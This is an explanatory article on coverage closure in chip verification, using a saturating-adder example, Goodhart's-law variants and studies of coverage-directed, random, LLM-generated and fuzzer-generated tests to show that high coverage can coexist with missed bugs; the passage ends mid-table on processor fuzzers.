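# Coverage closure as a proxy for hardware correctness, and what happens when AI optimizes it

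## What coverage measures and what it leaves out

In chip design, coverage is a record of what a set of tests has made a design do: which lines of its code ran, which situations on the engineers' list came up, and which written rules applied. Teams use it to judge whether they have tested a design enough to manufacture it. A mistake found in finished silicon usually means correcting the design and making the chip again, which the industry calls a respin. Finding such mistakes beforehand is called functional verification, and it takes up roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects.

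Digital designers write a chip as code before it is turned into gates. This register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog, specifies what each register will hold after the next clock tick. An ordinary computer can simulate it cycle by cycle. The hardware being simulated is called the design under test, and the code that engineers write around it to test it is called the testbench. A testbench has three parts. The stimulus is the sequence of inputs that a test applies. The checker checks whether the design behaved correctly, often by comparing it with a reference model, which is a separate model of the intended behaviour. The coverage model is the list of things to count while the tests run.

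A large hardware design has too many possible input sequences to simulate them all. A single 32-bit input has about 4 billion possible values, two of them have about 18 billion billion combinations, and the values already stored inside the design multiply that number further. *On verification coverage metrics in formal verification and speeding verification closure* therefore describes simulation as a sampling process over the possible input sequences. In formal verification, a tool instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every input sequence. But Qadeer and Tasiran write in *Promising Directions in Hardware Design Verification* that formal techniques, though exhaustive, do not scale as simulation does. For most of a large design, then, a team has to rely on sampling, and it needs some measure of what the sample included.

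### Code, functional and assertion coverage

According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, verification engineers first tracked coverage in a spreadsheet. They read the specification, listed a test for each feature, wrote the tests by hand and ticked them off as they passed. If 32 of 80 tests were done, coverage was 40%. This percentage did not account for features missing from the list. Engineers wanted a measure based on the design itself, and because RTL resembles a programming language, they could borrow one from software.

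Code coverage is the share of RTL lines, branches, conditions, signal toggles and state transitions that the tests exercised, and the simulator collects it automatically. Line coverage counts the statements that ran. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so fully covering an "if" requires running it with its condition both true and false. Condition coverage applies to the separate terms inside the decision. Transition coverage counts the steps that the tests took between states in a finite-state machine, a circuit that moves among a fixed set of states such as idle, start, data and stop. Toggle coverage counts the bits that went from 0 to 1 and back. Covered's *Coverage Metrics*, from the manual of an open-source coverage tool, warns that full toggle coverage does not show that a signal of several bits took every value. For example, a two-bit signal that goes 0, 3, 0 has toggled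 both bits without ever holding 1 or 2.

Functional coverage arrived with constrained-random stimulus, in which engineers write rules for legal input instead of writing each test by hand, and a tool generates a massive number of tests from those rules. One random test might exercise several features, so engineers could no longer track features by ticking off a list of tests. They began to list situations instead, and functional coverage is the share of those that occurred. Each item in the list is a bin, which may be a single value, a range of values or a combination of two ranges. Combinations come from "crossing" two lists. In Electronic Design's example, crossing four types of network packet with three addressing schemes gives 12 bins. Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi observe in *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage* that the score therefore reflects the quality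 of the test plan as much as that of the tests. A situation that nobody thought of has no bin, so leaving it untested doesn't lower the score.

The third kind, assertion coverage, concerns rules that engineers write about the design's signals, such as "after a request, a grant follows within four cycles". Many of these assertions have the form "A implies B" and pass whenever A doesn't happen. As Design & Reuse points out, a run without failures may therefore mean that an assertion held or that it never had the opportunity to execute. Assertion coverage removes some of this ambiguity by reporting the share of assertions whose triggering condition occurred. A tool may also count separately how often A happened and how often B followed.

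Simulation tools can merge all of these into one percentage, with weights the user picks. Verification leads still look at code and functional coverage separately, but the merged number is convenient for reporting a project's progress.

### Coverage in the decision to manufacture

Coverage closure means both the work of raising coverage to its target and the state of having reached it. It matters most at tape-out, when a team sends the finished design to be manufactured. According to Borowczak's university lecture *Coverage & The Road Ahead*, large chip companies hold readiness reviews and don't allow tape-out without closure, which typically means 100% code coverage and at least 98% functional coverage.

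Company documents are more specific. Engineers from several firms presented their sign-off rules at an industry meeting in November 2020. According to *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, 2020), the processor designer Arm required tests to cover 95% of lines and branches and 95% of toggles, and engineers had to explain every item left uncovered. The first tier of functional coverage had to be complete, and the second had to be in the high nineties. Arm also required all checkers to be on, all tests to pass, and a set volume of soak testing (running generated tests in bulk to look for failures) to finish without a failure.

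Infineon, which makes microcontrollers for cars, counted a bin or branch as covered only if the test that reached it had passed (Blackmore, 2020, *Pre-silicon digital verification sign-off at Infineon ATV MC*). It also had a target for soak testing, and its teams qualified the testbench itself, partly by planting faults in the design and seeing whether the testbench detected them. Graphcore, which makes AI processors, took a different view of how binding this fault planting, known as mutation testing, should be. Its certificate template (Wood, 2020, *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*) includes a question about whether functional coverage is 100% and another about mutation testing, which is marked "Not gating" in brackets.

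Under the published procedure of OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, a hardware block enters the final verification stage once the team has met all coverage metrics and checked its waivers, which are decisions to leave particular items out of the count. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist*, for a block that computes keyed hashes, lists code coverage at 100 and functional coverage at 100 as separate items, both marked "Done".

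None of these organisations signs off on coverage alone, but coverage is unusual among their criteria. A tool computes it as a percentage with a natural maximum, and a reviewer who has never read the testbench can see at a glance whether it has reached its target. The quality of the checkers is much harder to report as a number.

Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024, and that logic and functional errors remained a major contributor to respins. Harry Foster, who presents the results, does not blame any single factor and cites software, security, power and timing problems alongside the traditional ones. The 5% figure covers both projects that closed coverage and projects that did not, so it cannot be used to measure the value of closure, but it does give some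 idea of how often the sign-off process as a whole misses problems.

### What a hole proves

*Accelerating Coverage Closure with AI-Based Verification Space Optimization*, from the verification tool vendor Synopsys, bases a good argument for coverage on the maxim "if you haven't exercised it, you haven't verified it." A simulation cannot trigger a bug in logic it never exercised, so a hole in a coverage report proves that a test is missing. This holds regardless of how good the checker is or how many thousands of tests have passed, and few other verification measurements are as conclusive.

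A hole is also specific enough to show engineers where to add tests. Borowczak's lecture has an exercise on a UART, the circuit behind a serial port, whose tests have covered 97% of lines, 92% of branches, every toggle, every state of its state machine, 85% of the transitions between states, and 78% of the functional bins. The UART isn't ready to ship, and the transitions are the place to start, because the ones that tests miss are typically error paths, such as a timeout, an overflow, or a reset in the middle of a frame. Someone who knew only that all 50 tests had passed wouldn't know where to look. Holes can also expose gaps in the plan. Electronic Design notes that uncovered code may mean the team's feature list was inadequate.

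Defenders of coverage accept two qualifications. Some bins are unreachable because no legal input can produce the combination, so engineers need to explain those holes rather than write tests for them. Code coverage also can't reveal that the designer forgot to implement a feature, because it only measures code that exists.

Tests can exercise logic without verifying it, and the people who build coverage tools say so clearly. Verification Academy's *Kinds of Coverage* gives the standard warning that 100% code coverage does not mean 100% of the functionality was verified. Eslinger and his co-authors, who work at Siemens, go further and say that the "sole value" of code coverage is to point out unverified areas.

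They support this with the example of a small state machine whose two outputs must never be on together. A test of that requirement passes in simulation, a formal tool proves it for all inputs, and both coverage reports show 100% code coverage. But the machine can stay in its second state for more than three cycles, which violates another requirement. That requirement was missing from the test plan, so no test triggered the fault and no assertion checked for it. Once an engineer writes the assertion, the formal tool finds a counterexample, while the simulation still passes with the same inputs as before. Coverage is necessary for verification, except for unreachable bins, but it is not sufficient.

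### From a bug to a failure report

To see what exactly is missing, it helps to follow one bug through a simulation. Three things must happen before anyone hears of it.

To detect a bug, the stimulus must first make the faulty code compute a wrong value. Running the faulty line is usually not enough, because most faulty lines compute the right value most of the time. The error must then propagate to a point that the checker observes, such as an output or an internal signal used in an assertion. Many errors never reach such a point, for example because a downstream multiplexer selects another value that cycle or the next operation overwrites the register before anything reads it. Finally, the checker must report a failure, which requires it to be enabled, check the right signal at the right time, and compare that signal with the correct expected value.

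Synopsys acknowledges the later links in an aside, naming "bug effect propagation and checker quality" as further key factors, but the usual coverage metrics barely measure either.

| Measure | Did the stimulus trigger the bug? | Did the error reach an observed point? | Did the checker report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Partial record: the faulty line ran, perhaps never with values that make it fail | No record | No record |
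| Functional coverage | Recorded only if a bin singles out the failing situation | No record | No record |
| Assertion coverage | Recorded only if the assertion's condition singles out the failing situation | No record | Partial record: a rule had occasion to apply, perhaps one that permits the error |

Simulation coverage is also a loose measure because it counts any logic that the inputs exercise, whether or not a check depends on it. Formal coverage can be stricter and count only the logic needed for a proof. Eslinger and colleagues compared the two on a state machine, using one assertion that no more than one bit of a certain output is ever on. The simulation report showed most of the design as covered, but the proof used a few signal assignments and none of the bits that hold the machine's state. The assertion was the only check, and it would have passed whatever values those bits held.

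Under Infineon's rule, coverage counts only when the test passes, so a team cannot claim a bin based on a failed test. But a test with a weak checker can still pass when the design is wrong. The mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a testbench detects, measures all three links at once, though only for the planted faults.

### A saturating adder

A small circuit makes the gap countable. An 8-bit saturating adder takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 255, and outputs their sum, except that any sum above 255 comes out as 255. Image and audio hardware uses such adders so that a bright pixel plus a bright pixel gives white instead of wrapping round to something dark. The circuit first forms a 9-bit sum, which has room for the largest possible total, 510, and then decides whether to cap it:

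```systemverilog
sum = a + b;            // sum has 9 bits
if (sum > 256)          // should be: sum > 255
  y = 255;
else
  y = sum[7:0];         // the lower 8 bits
```

The designer has compared the sum with 256 where the specification requires 255, an easy mistake because 8 bits can hold 256 values. The code is correct for every sum except 256. At 256 it takes the wrong branch, and because the lower eight bits of 256 are all zero, it outputs 0 instead of 255. Of the 65,536 possible input pairs, 255 add up to 256, from (1, 255) to (255, 1).

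Suppose the coverage model has three bins for each input: 0, the range 1 to 254, and 255. Crossing them gives nine bins. The choice is an ordinary one. Borowczak's lecture uses the same three ranges for the bytes that a serial port transmits, and they embody the sensible idea that trouble collects at the extremes. Now take nine vectors, a vector being one pair of inputs, in this order:

| *a* | *b* | *a+b* | Correct output | Output of the faulty code | Branch |
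|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 255 | 510 | 255 | 255 | cap |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass through |
| 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 | pass through |
| 255 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 | pass through |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | pass through |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | pass through |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | pass through |
| 100 | 255 | 355 | 255 | 255 | cap |
| 255 | 100 | 355 | 255 | 255 | cap |

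The nine vectors run every line and take both branches. They also toggle every bit of the inputs, the sum and the output in both directions. The top bit of the sum, for instance, falls between the first vector and the second and rises again at the eighth. Each of the nine crossed bins holds one vector. Line, branch, toggle and cross coverage are therefore all at 100%, yet no sum equals 256. Checking every output against a perfect reference model would have found no error, because the faulty adder and the correct one give the same outputs on these nine vectors.

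A generator that picks both inputs uniformly at random fills most of the bins quickly, but four of them contain a single pair each: (0, 0), (0, 255), (255, 0) and (255, 255). On average, it takes 65,536/4 vectors to hit the first of these corners, another 65,536/3 to hit the second, 65,536/2 for the third and 65,536 for the last, or about 137,000 in total. The bug affects 255 of the 65,536 possible pairs, so on average the generator first triggers it after about 257 vectors and has triggered it about 530 times by the time it fills the last bin. The chance that it fills all nine bins without triggering the bug is less than one in 180 million.

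A report of 100% coverage, with no failures and a full reference model as the checker, is very strong evidence that this bug is absent if the tests came from the random generator. If the tests were the nine vectors, the same report is no evidence at all, because both versions of the adder would have produced it. The bins are the same in both cases, but the random generator filled them as a by-product of running a great many tests, and those tests would have caught the bug.

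A team could test an 8-bit adder on all 65,536 input pairs. The example is small so that the counts can be exact, but the problem is worse at realistic sizes. With 32-bit inputs, a uniform generator would almost never reach the corners, so engineers would bias it, for example to choose 0, the maximum or a value in between with equal probability. For the 8-bit adder, such a generator fills the nine bins in about 25 vectors and triggers the bug in roughly one run out of thirty. For a 32-bit adder with the same slip at its own limit, it still fills the bins in about 25 vectors, but each vector has only about one chance in 13 billion of triggering the bug, so full coverage provides almost no evidence that the bug is absent.

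A coverage model with a bin for a sum of exactly 256 could have exposed the bug. Infineon's plan includes methods for deriving such items, among them boundary value analysis and error guessing from experience. An engineer who applied boundary analysis to the sum as well as to the inputs would probably have listed this one, but that engineer would already have suspected the place where the bug was. A coverage model is a set of guesses about where bugs might be, and 100% coverage means that the tests have reached every place on that list.

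A tenth vector, (128, 128), has a sum of 256, which triggers the bug, and the output is wrongly 0. If the only checker is an assertion that *y* equals *a+b* whenever *a+b* is below 256, it passes, because it does not apply to this sum. The assertion is true of a correct adder, and an engineer might well write it first. The testbench also needs an assertion for sums of 256 and above, but assertion coverage does not show that one is missing. The existing assertion counts as covered because its condition occurred in six of the nine earlier vectors, with the right output each time. After ten vectors, every measure is at 100% and the log contains no failure, even though the bug has produced a wrong output.

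The coverage tools would also have recorded (128, 128) as adding no coverage, because it runs lines that had already run and falls in the bin that (100, 100) had already filled. A generator that kept only the tests that raised coverage would have discarded the only one of the ten vectors that triggered the bug.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The nine vectors are an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In verification, the regularity is that well-covered designs have usually been tested a lot and so have fewer bugs left. The pressure comes from any person or program that tries to raise the coverage percentage directly.

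The usual statement of Goodhart's law combines several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. A team that keeps the best-covered of a hundred test suites gets one that is partly good at testing and partly lucky with easy bins. In the extremal variant, selection leads to cases where the proxy's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Coverage that tracked bug-finding across ordinary runs of thousands of tests stops tracking it for a suite of nine vectors at 100%. In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal, for example by writing a test only to get an uncovered line marked as covered. In the adversarial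 variant, someone with their own goals exploits the measure. An engineer with a bonus for closure, for example, might declare the hard bins unreachable to have them excluded from the count.

Eslinger and colleagues give an example of the causal kind. A simulation has covered everything in a small design except one line. Instead of adjusting the simulation to reach that line, an engineer writes a formal property that nearly repeats it: when this input is on, this internal signal is on. The tool proves the property and marks the line as covered, which raises the merged report to 100%. The property doesn't correspond to any design requirement or test plan item. Eslinger and colleagues named it "a_bogus". They recommend instead proving a property about what the design must do, in this case that its three outputs never be on together. That proof also covers the line.

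The variants overlap in practice, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. The nine vectors are an extremal case when viewed as an unusual point among possible test suites, and a causal case when viewed as the choice of an engineer trying to fill the bins. The classification is still useful because the remedies differ. Regressional error comes with any inexact measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it cannot be avoided, so a team can only discount the score. Causal error calls for checking how each bin was filled, and adversarial error calls for checking who can change the count.

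*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps between them occur. Both forms could occur with the adder. If the team spent a week steering tests into a last few irrelevant bins, it would waste the week, which is the weak form. If it replaced the 137,000 random vectors with the nine because they reach the same coverage, it would lose some 530 chances to catch the bug and see no change in its report, which is the strong form.

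That replacement resembles real practice. Chattar's slides from Arm describe a machine-learning tool that uses past runs to estimate how likely each type of random test is to hit each functional bin, then redistributes the runs to hit the same bins with the fewest tests. In his example, 2,650 tests reached an average functional coverage of 77.73%, where the original mix had needed 5,976 tests to reach 77.68%. The reduction in machine time is impressive, but Chattar doesn't report how many bugs either set found, so we don't know whether the other 3,326 tests were redundant for finding bugs or only for filling bins. He also describes random simulation as very inefficient but effective at finding "hard to think of" bugs, and in the adder the same vectors made it both inefficient and effective. Arm had some protection because it also analysed past bugs to see which types of test were likely to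 find more, and it ran its soak tests.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and they single out artificial intelligence for that reason. An engineer closing coverage by hand optimizes it slowly and usually knows what the design is for. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants report using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, although only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The leading uses include test generation and coverage modeling and analysis.

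## Test suites generated to satisfy coverage, compared with random ones

For the adder, nine chosen vectors reached full coverage and missed a bug that random vectors would almost certainly have caught. That example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens in real systems. The most direct measurements come from software. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues used a tool to generate tests for seven control systems with coverage as its target, then compared the planted faults those tests detected with those detected by random tests of the same total length.

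Four of the systems were two parts of a cockpit display manager and the vertical and lateral logic of a flight guidance system, all from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. The fifth was a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The last two were the infusion manager and the alarms of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. Aviation standards require structural coverage (coverage of the code itself), so suppliers have a strong reason to automate achieving it.

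### How far control software resembles hardware

The researchers translated all seven systems into Lustre, a language in which a program is a set of equations. At each step the program reads its inputs, computes every variable exactly once and issues its outputs. Delay variables hold values from earlier steps. RTL works in much the same way, with registers for delay variables and clock ticks for steps. Meng, Gay and Whalen write in *Ensuring the Observability of Structural Test Obligations* that Lustre compiles to C and also to VHDL, a hardware description language. In both Lustre and RTL, an error may have to pass through several layers of logic, over several cycles, before it shows at an output.

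The study's setup resembles hardware verification only in part. The largest of the seven systems has 11,439 operators, which is tiny compared with a modern processor. The random tests lasted two to ten steps, while a hardware simulation can run for millions of cycles. Any input could take any valid value at any step, whereas requests and replies on a hardware bus must follow a legal order. The study also measured only structural coverage, not functional bins. Its percentages therefore don't carry over to chips, but the mechanism behind them probably does.

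### The four criteria

Each criterion lists obligations, the items that tests must exercise. For the expression *(a and b) and (not c or d)*, a test is a set of values for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, written in that order. Condition coverage requires each variable to be both true and false across the tests. The tests 1110 and 0001 achieve that, although the whole expression is false both times. Decision coverage requires the whole expression to be both true and false, which 1111 and 1110 achieve while changing only *d*.

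Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires both of these, plus tests showing that each variable can change the result independently. Five tests are enough here: 1111, 1110, 0111, 1011 and 1100. For example, 1111 and 0111 differ only in *a* and give different results. Avionics standards require MC/DC for critical software.

Even MC/DC applies to one expression at a time. A circuit of two gates shows the weakness:

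```
v   = in1 or in2
out = v and in3
```

The tests 100, 010, 001 and 111 satisfy MC/DC on both lines. Suppose the first line should have been "in1 and in2". None of the four tests reveals the mistake, because in the two tests where *v* is wrong, *in3* is 0 and the second gate blocks, or masks, the error. The tests 101, 011, 001 and 100 also satisfy MC/DC on both lines, and the first of them exposes the fault. For this reason, Whalen, Gay and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion in *Observable modified condition/decision coverage* (2013). Observable MC/DC also requires the effect of each condition to have an unmasked path to a variable the checker observes.

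### How the experiment worked

Gay and colleagues first made 250 mutants of each system, creating each mutant by inserting one operator or replacing one operator or variable. For the Rockwell Collins systems, they removed the few mutants that behaved exactly like the original.

The researchers used a model checker, a kind of formal verification tool, to generate coverage-directed tests. For each coverage obligation, they gave the tool the claim that the required situation never occurs. When the claim was false, the tool returned a sequence of inputs that made the situation occur, and they used that sequence as a test. They chose this method because, in principle, it reaches the highest coverage a system allows.

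Generating one test per obligation produces many redundant tests, and larger suites tend to find more faults simply because they are larger. The researchers therefore went through the tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. They repeated this to produce 50 compact suites for each system and criterion. They also generated 1,000 random tests for each system and matched each compact suite with a random suite drawn from these tests, with the same total number of steps.

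Finally, they ran every suite with two checkers. The output-only checker compared the system's outputs with the correct values, as is more common in practice. The maximum checker also compared every internal variable, which is usually impractical because someone has to specify a correct value for each one. Both had correct expected values for everything they checked, so a missed fault was due to the inputs or to masking.

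### Results with coverage as the target

The table gives the median percentage of mutants detected with the output-only checker. Each cell lists the figure for coverage-directed suites first, then the figure for random suites of equal length.

| System | Condition | Decision | MC/DC | Observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral guidance | 48.6 / 83.5 | 34.2 / 57.6 | 79.8 / 93.4 | 95.3 / 90.1 |
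| Vertical guidance | 45.6 / 76.2 | 31.0 / 41.1 | 59.3 / 78.2 | 97.5 / 77.4 |
| Display manager 1 | 18.2 / 25.0 | 13.1 / 32.2 | 18.6 / 36.0 | 90.5 / 83.5 |
| Display manager 2 | 75.7 / 77.8 | 48.1 / 70.8 | 79.8 / 86.0 | 95.7 / 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 21.7 / 2.0 | 20.1 / 2.0 | 23.3 / 2.0 | 26.9 / 2.0 |
| Infusion manager | 27.0 / 10.1 | 25.5 / 8.9 | 31.6 / 11.3 | 43.3 / 12.1 |
| Pump alarms | 40.5 / 14.6 | 35.7 / 14.6 | 40.5 / 14.6 | 58.3 / 15.4 |

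On the four Rockwell Collins systems, suites built for condition, decision or MC/DC coverage did worse than random suites in all twelve comparisons. Nearly all of the suites built for coverage had reached 100%.

On the docking and pump systems, the coverage-directed suites detected more mutants than the random ones in every comparison. Large parts of these systems become active only after a specific combination of inputs, which random tests rarely produce. Random tests met fewer than half of the MC/DC obligations for docking and detected 2% of the mutants. Hardware has many such states, such as an overflow that needs a full buffer, so random stimulus alone isn't enough either. But the suites generated for the three standard criteria still performed poorly, detecting at most 40.5% of the mutants in these systems.

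The two pump systems also had earlier versions with ten real faults between them, mostly omissions and ambiguities in the specification. For these, the researchers could measure only the share of tests that failed. On the infusion manager with the output-only checker, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, against 27.3% of the random ones. On the alarms, nearly all tests of both kinds failed under most criteria, but only 40.4% of the Observable MC/DC tests did, against more than 90% of the random ones. One fault probably explains much of this: the faulty version missed any alarm raised in the first step, and random inputs raised an alarm in that step in almost every test. The share of failing tests is a poor measure of how many different faults a suite finds, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the mutants.

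### Why the targeted tests missed faults

On lateral guidance, suites with full condition coverage detected 48.6% of the mutants when only the outputs were checked, but 93.8% with the maximum checker, which checks every internal variable. The random suites went from 83.5% to 97.9%. The gap shrank from 35 points to four, so the targeted tests had triggered nearly as many faults as the random ones, and most of the difference was in how often the errors reached an output. In the first display manager, the MC/DC suites went from 18.6% to 88.6%.

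Gay and colleagues attribute this to how the generator and the criteria interact. An obligation requires a test to reach a piece of code and exercise it in a certain way, but doesn't constrain what happens afterwards. The model checker tends to return short tests, often of one or two steps, that change a few inputs and leave the rest at 0 or false. In the two-gate circuit, a test for the first gate doesn't need *in3*, so *in3* stays at 0 and masks the result. Random tests vary every input at every step and run longer, which gives an error more chances to reach an output. The researchers object that a tool can do exactly what the criterion requires and still produce poor tests; they don't attribute the result to any special merit in random testing.

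Whether a test suite satisfies MC/DC also depends on how the designer writes the code. If the two-gate circuit were a single line, *(in1 or in2) and in3*, the four tests that missed the fault would no longer satisfy MC/DC. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) compared four avionics systems written both ways. Suites that satisfied MC/DC on the split-up versions reached only 13% to 68% MC/DC coverage on equivalent versions with long expressions. Splitting expressions makes coverage easier to reach without changing the system's behaviour, which they call "cheating" the criterion.

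Requiring observability recovers much of the lost fault detection. Observable MC/DC suites beat random ones on all seven systems in the table. The follow-up by Meng and colleagues added the same requirement to simpler criteria and tested it on five industrial and forty open-source systems. On the industrial systems with split-up expressions, the requirement raised the share of mutants detected at the outputs from 32% to 70% for branch coverage suites and from 48% to 86% for condition coverage suites. The latter matched Observable MC/DC, which suggests that propagation mattered more there than the strictness of the original criterion. The gain was smaller on the open-source systems, where detection by MC/DC suites rose from 57% to 65%. Test generation also took longer, and some obligations became impossible to meet or too hard for the tool to solve. Two of the follow-up's three authors had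 worked on the original study, so this larger test of the idea is hardly independent.

### Coverage as a filter

The same experiment produced a result more favourable to coverage. Gay and colleagues also applied their reduction procedure to the 1,000 random tests, keeping only those that covered something new. They used coverage here to select tests that had been generated without it.

Lateral guidance gives the cleanest comparison. Suites generated by the model checker and suites filtered from random tests both had 100% condition coverage, so their coverage reports would have been identical. But the model checker's suites detected 48.6% of the mutants, while the filtered suites detected 81.5%. Length doesn't explain the difference, since purely random suites detected 83.5% when they were as long as the model checker's suites and 80.2% when they were as long as the filtered ones.

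Selecting random tests by coverage also did slightly better than selecting them without regard to coverage. With MC/DC as the filter, detection rose from 76.6% to 81.9% on vertical guidance and from 88.1% to 90.9% on the second display manager. The largest relative gain for any system and criterion was 13.1%. The filter made no difference on the docking system, and the researchers explain this partly by noting that the random tests did not reach full coverage there.

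*TestSelector* (2022), which looked at bugs in students' programs, offers some independent support. Suites of 30 tests chosen by coverage from a pool of 900 random tests found more bugs than suites of 30 chosen at random. In two of the seven projects, though, choosing tests by input size worked best.

These comparisons hold suite size fixed. A filtered suite can never detect more bugs than the full pool it came from, and it may detect fewer. In the adder example, a coverage filter would have discarded the one vector that triggered the bug. It is safer to generate tests by some other method, use coverage to find what they left unexercised, and keep the tests that added nothing to the score if there is time to run them. Gay and colleagues recommend applying coverage after generation to find such gaps, and note that the engineers who first promoted MC/DC gave the same advice.

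Tests derived from a specification can also detect faults that random tests with higher coverage miss. In a case study on control software, *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) compared such tests with random runs of up to 100,000 steps. The specification-based tests covered 76.8% of lines, against 96.3% for the longest random run, but they detected three mutants that every random run missed.

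### Fewer bugs than expected in covered code

If coverage were as poor a guide as the results from targeted suites suggest, covered code in a large product should contain as many bugs as uncovered code. In *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density in a Large Industrial Software Project*, Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues checked this on SAP HANA, a database system with millions of lines of code and more than 100,000 automated tests.

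The researchers collected 16,215 bug fixes made between May 2016 and April 2017, along with 72 coverage measurements spread over the year. For each fix, they checked whether existing tests already ran the code that the fix changed. If tests cover 70% of the lines and coverage makes no difference, about 70% of the bugs should be in covered lines. In 70 of the 72 periods, fewer bugs than expected were in covered lines. They counted unclear cases as covered, which worked against their hypothesis.

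The effect was consistent, but the researchers say it was not large. Of the fixes, 51.5% were in code that the tests had executed without exposing the bug. A statistical test that paired the expected and actual numbers in each period gave a very clear result. A second test, which treated them as independent, gave a p-value of 0.063, which the researchers count as significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They don't claim to have shown causation. Code that is hard to test, such as the handling of rare errors, may be left uncovered and may have more bugs for that same reason.

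Both findings can hold because the coverage came about in different ways. SAP's tests were written to check functions, performance and old bugs, and they covered lines of code as a side effect. In the avionics experiment, the generator produced the coverage directly and did little else. Gay, Staats and colleagues point out in *Moving the Goalposts* that studies linking coverage to fault detection typically hold the method of generation fixed. A team that switches to a generator aimed at coverage therefore can't assume that the link will still hold.

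Bach and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that setting coverage goals improves quality. They compared covered with uncovered lines in one product, but didn't compare teams with and without goals. If SAP's engineers met a higher goal with tests like those the model checker generated, most of the bugs in the newly covered lines might remain.

Other software studies are divided. Bach and colleagues cite two industrial projects in which higher coverage went with proportionally fewer defects. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured 31,000 suites for five Java systems. According to *Silent Success* (2026), they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection after controlling for suite size, and advised against using coverage as a quality target.

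### Tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited that Java study in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using 101,123 tests from 11 language models and real bugs from open-source projects. When the models saw the correct version of the code, the correlation across models between average branch coverage and bug detection was 0.86. That figure is based on only 13 data points, one per model plus a second for each of the two models run both with and without extended reasoning. Within a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2.

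This complicates the explanation from *Moving the Goalposts*, because the link was weak even with the generator held fixed. Possibly, nobody had asked these models to maximize coverage, so a more capable model wrote tests that were better in both respects. For anyone training one model to raise its coverage, the weak correlation within a model matters more, because it gives little reason to expect that the model's higher-coverage suites will catch more bugs. Coverage may also have little room left to vary. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that line coverage was bunched near 100% while mutation scores differed widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11.

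When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy version instead, coverage correlated only weakly with detection, both within and across models. In one example, a text-comparison function wrongly treated two equal strings as different because they had different types. The model wrote a test that required this result, as if it were intended. Verification engineers also work on code that may be wrong, so this setup is the closer parallel to chip design. A separate reference model protects against this mistake because the expected outputs don't come from the code under test, but that protection is missing when a language model reads the RTL and writes the checks itself.

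## Processor fuzzers tested on injected bugs

Processors often already have a separate reference model. The instruction set architecture (ISA) defines what each instruction must do to the registers and memory that software can see, and an ISA simulator implements this definition. Engineers can run the same test program on the simulator and on the processor's RTL and compare the results. Because the simulator computes the expected results, nobody has to write or understand the test program. This makes processors a good place to measure what coverage adds, since researchers can keep the test generator and the checker fixed and switch only the coverage feedback on or off.

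### How a processor fuzzer works

Fuzzing means testing with very large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A processor fuzzer begins with seeds, which are usually short programs made of randomly chosen instructions, and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its pool and mutates it, for example by replacing or deleting instructions.
2. It runs the new program on the simulated RTL and records coverage.
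3. It compares the result with the reference model and reports any difference as a possible bug.
4. If the program covered something new, it adds the program to the pool.

In the last step, the fuzzer uses coverage feedback to choose which programs to keep. *ReFuzz* (2025) calls these programs "interesting tests". Gay and colleagues similarly used coverage to filter random tests, but a fuzzer also builds later tests from the ones it keeps, so coverage guides the whole search.

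Steering by coverage can reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs to find a bug. Suppose a bug appears only after three unlikely steps, and a random change to a program has a one in a thousand chance of producing each. A generator that must produce all three at once needs about a billion attempts. A fuzzer that saves each program that reaches a new step, then mutates it to reach the next, needs about three thousand. This works only if the coverage measure registers each step as new and later mutations preserve the earlier steps.

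Fuzzers differ in what they measure. Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) compare them in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey they call ARCUS. Several fuzzers count activity around multiplexers, the circuits that select one of their inputs.

| Fuzzer | What counts as new |
|---|---|
| RFUZZ | A multiplexer's select signal switches |
| DifuzzRTL | The registers that control multiplexers take a new combination of values |
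| ProcessorFuzz | The control and status registers, which hold settings such as the privilege level, change in a new way |
| TheHuzz | Ordinary code coverage rises: lines, branches, expressions, toggles or state machines |
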